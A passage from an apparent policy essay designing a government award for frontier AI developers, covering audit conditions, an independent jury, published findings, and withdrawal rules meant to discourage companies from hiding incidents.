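|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every developer whose best general-purpose model is at most a year behind the leader; free entry | Exclusion, favour |
| Evidence | Outside audit of the whole company, at the second assurance level or above | False assurance |
| Independent jury | Seven experts whom ministers neither choose nor overrule | Favour |
| Published reasons | Criteria a year in advance; a written finding on every eligible developer | Favour, displaced law |
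| Power to give no award | The jury decides alone, and the organisers' budget stays the same | False assurance |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the audit's main findings no longer hold | False assurance |
| Withdrawal | Suspension within a week of a serious incident; a decision within 60 days | False assurance |

The one-year cutoff for eligibility follows Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI. The jury should measure the gap with a public benchmark that it names in advance. Otherwise, officials could change the cutoff to admit a national champion. The rule would cover Chinese developers and those that release open-weight models, though some would ignore an honour from a foreign government.

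A developer would have to meet every condition, so that excellent research couldn't make up for an undisclosed incident. The conditions would include an audit whose publication the company can't veto, a deadline for reporting incidents, and protection for staff who raise concerns. The jury would treat a condition as unmet if evidence for it was missing. It would also read the confidential version of the audit, since METR's reviewers found that Anthropic's public report gave too favourable an impression of the company's monitoring.

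Finding seven independent experts for the jury would be hard. Suppose there are six developers, and any given expert has a 30% chance of having worked for, or taken money from, each of them. If these ties are unrelated, only about 12% of experts have none, so the government would need about 60 qualified candidates to fill seven seats. Letting jurors sit out decisions about companies they have ties to doesn't solve this in a contest, because they can still help those companies by marking down their rivals. A national science academy could propose the jurors, a cross-party committee could confirm them, and ministers could present the trophy.

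The written findings would cover every eligible developer, including those that didn't enter, and state which conditions each had met, based on public evidence. This approach borrows from public ratings and would give legislators some information about the companies that stay out. Companies would see the findings first and could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. Details that could help an attacker would go in an annex for legislators with security clearance.

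In some years nobody may deserve to win, and the first year could easily be one of them because the second assurance level is still a goal. Organisers who have planned a ceremony will want a winner anyway. An agency that wants more members can also become reluctant to lose any, as happened under OSHA's growth targets. A fixed budget would remove one reason to lower the standard, but the minister would still be disappointed if nobody won, and so shouldn't have a vote.

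Withdrawal needs more care than it might seem, because an automatic rule encourages concealment. Suppose the award is worth $40 million to its holder and the public has a 25% chance of discovering an incident that the company hides. If every serious incident ends the award, disclosure costs the company $40 million, while hiding the incident costs it $10 million on average. The government would have to add a penalty of more than $120 million for concealment to make disclosure the better choice. If a company that reports promptly has only a 20% chance of losing the award, disclosure costs $8 million on average, and it pays to be honest even without a penalty. (These figures are invented too.)

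The jury should therefore suspend the award after any serious incident but withdraw it permanently only if the company hid the incident, missed the deadline, or turned out not to have the practices it won for. Some people will think this too lenient when someone has died. The jury could make an exception for deaths, but companies would then be more tempted to hide them.

Some false assurance would remain even with these safeguards. The winner would shorten "External Scrutiny Award" to "award-winning AI" in its advertisements. A licence for the logo could require the year and the full title, but it couldn't control what customers remember. Developers would also still have a reason to favour work the jury can see over work it can't.

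The design does least to prevent the award from taking the place of legislation. Published findings could help legislators, but none of the seven features stops a minister from citing the award as proof that no law is needed. The government could reduce that risk by creating the award in a statute that also sets a date for the legislature to vote on binding rules, though a later legislature could still postpone the vote.

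Officials could still favour a developer outside the award. An independent jury has no control over contracts, permits or early access to models, and officials who wanted to help a particular developer would find these more useful than an award. Small companies would be spared the cost of applying, but they would still compete with a winner that had the government's praise, including for customers they could have served just as safely.
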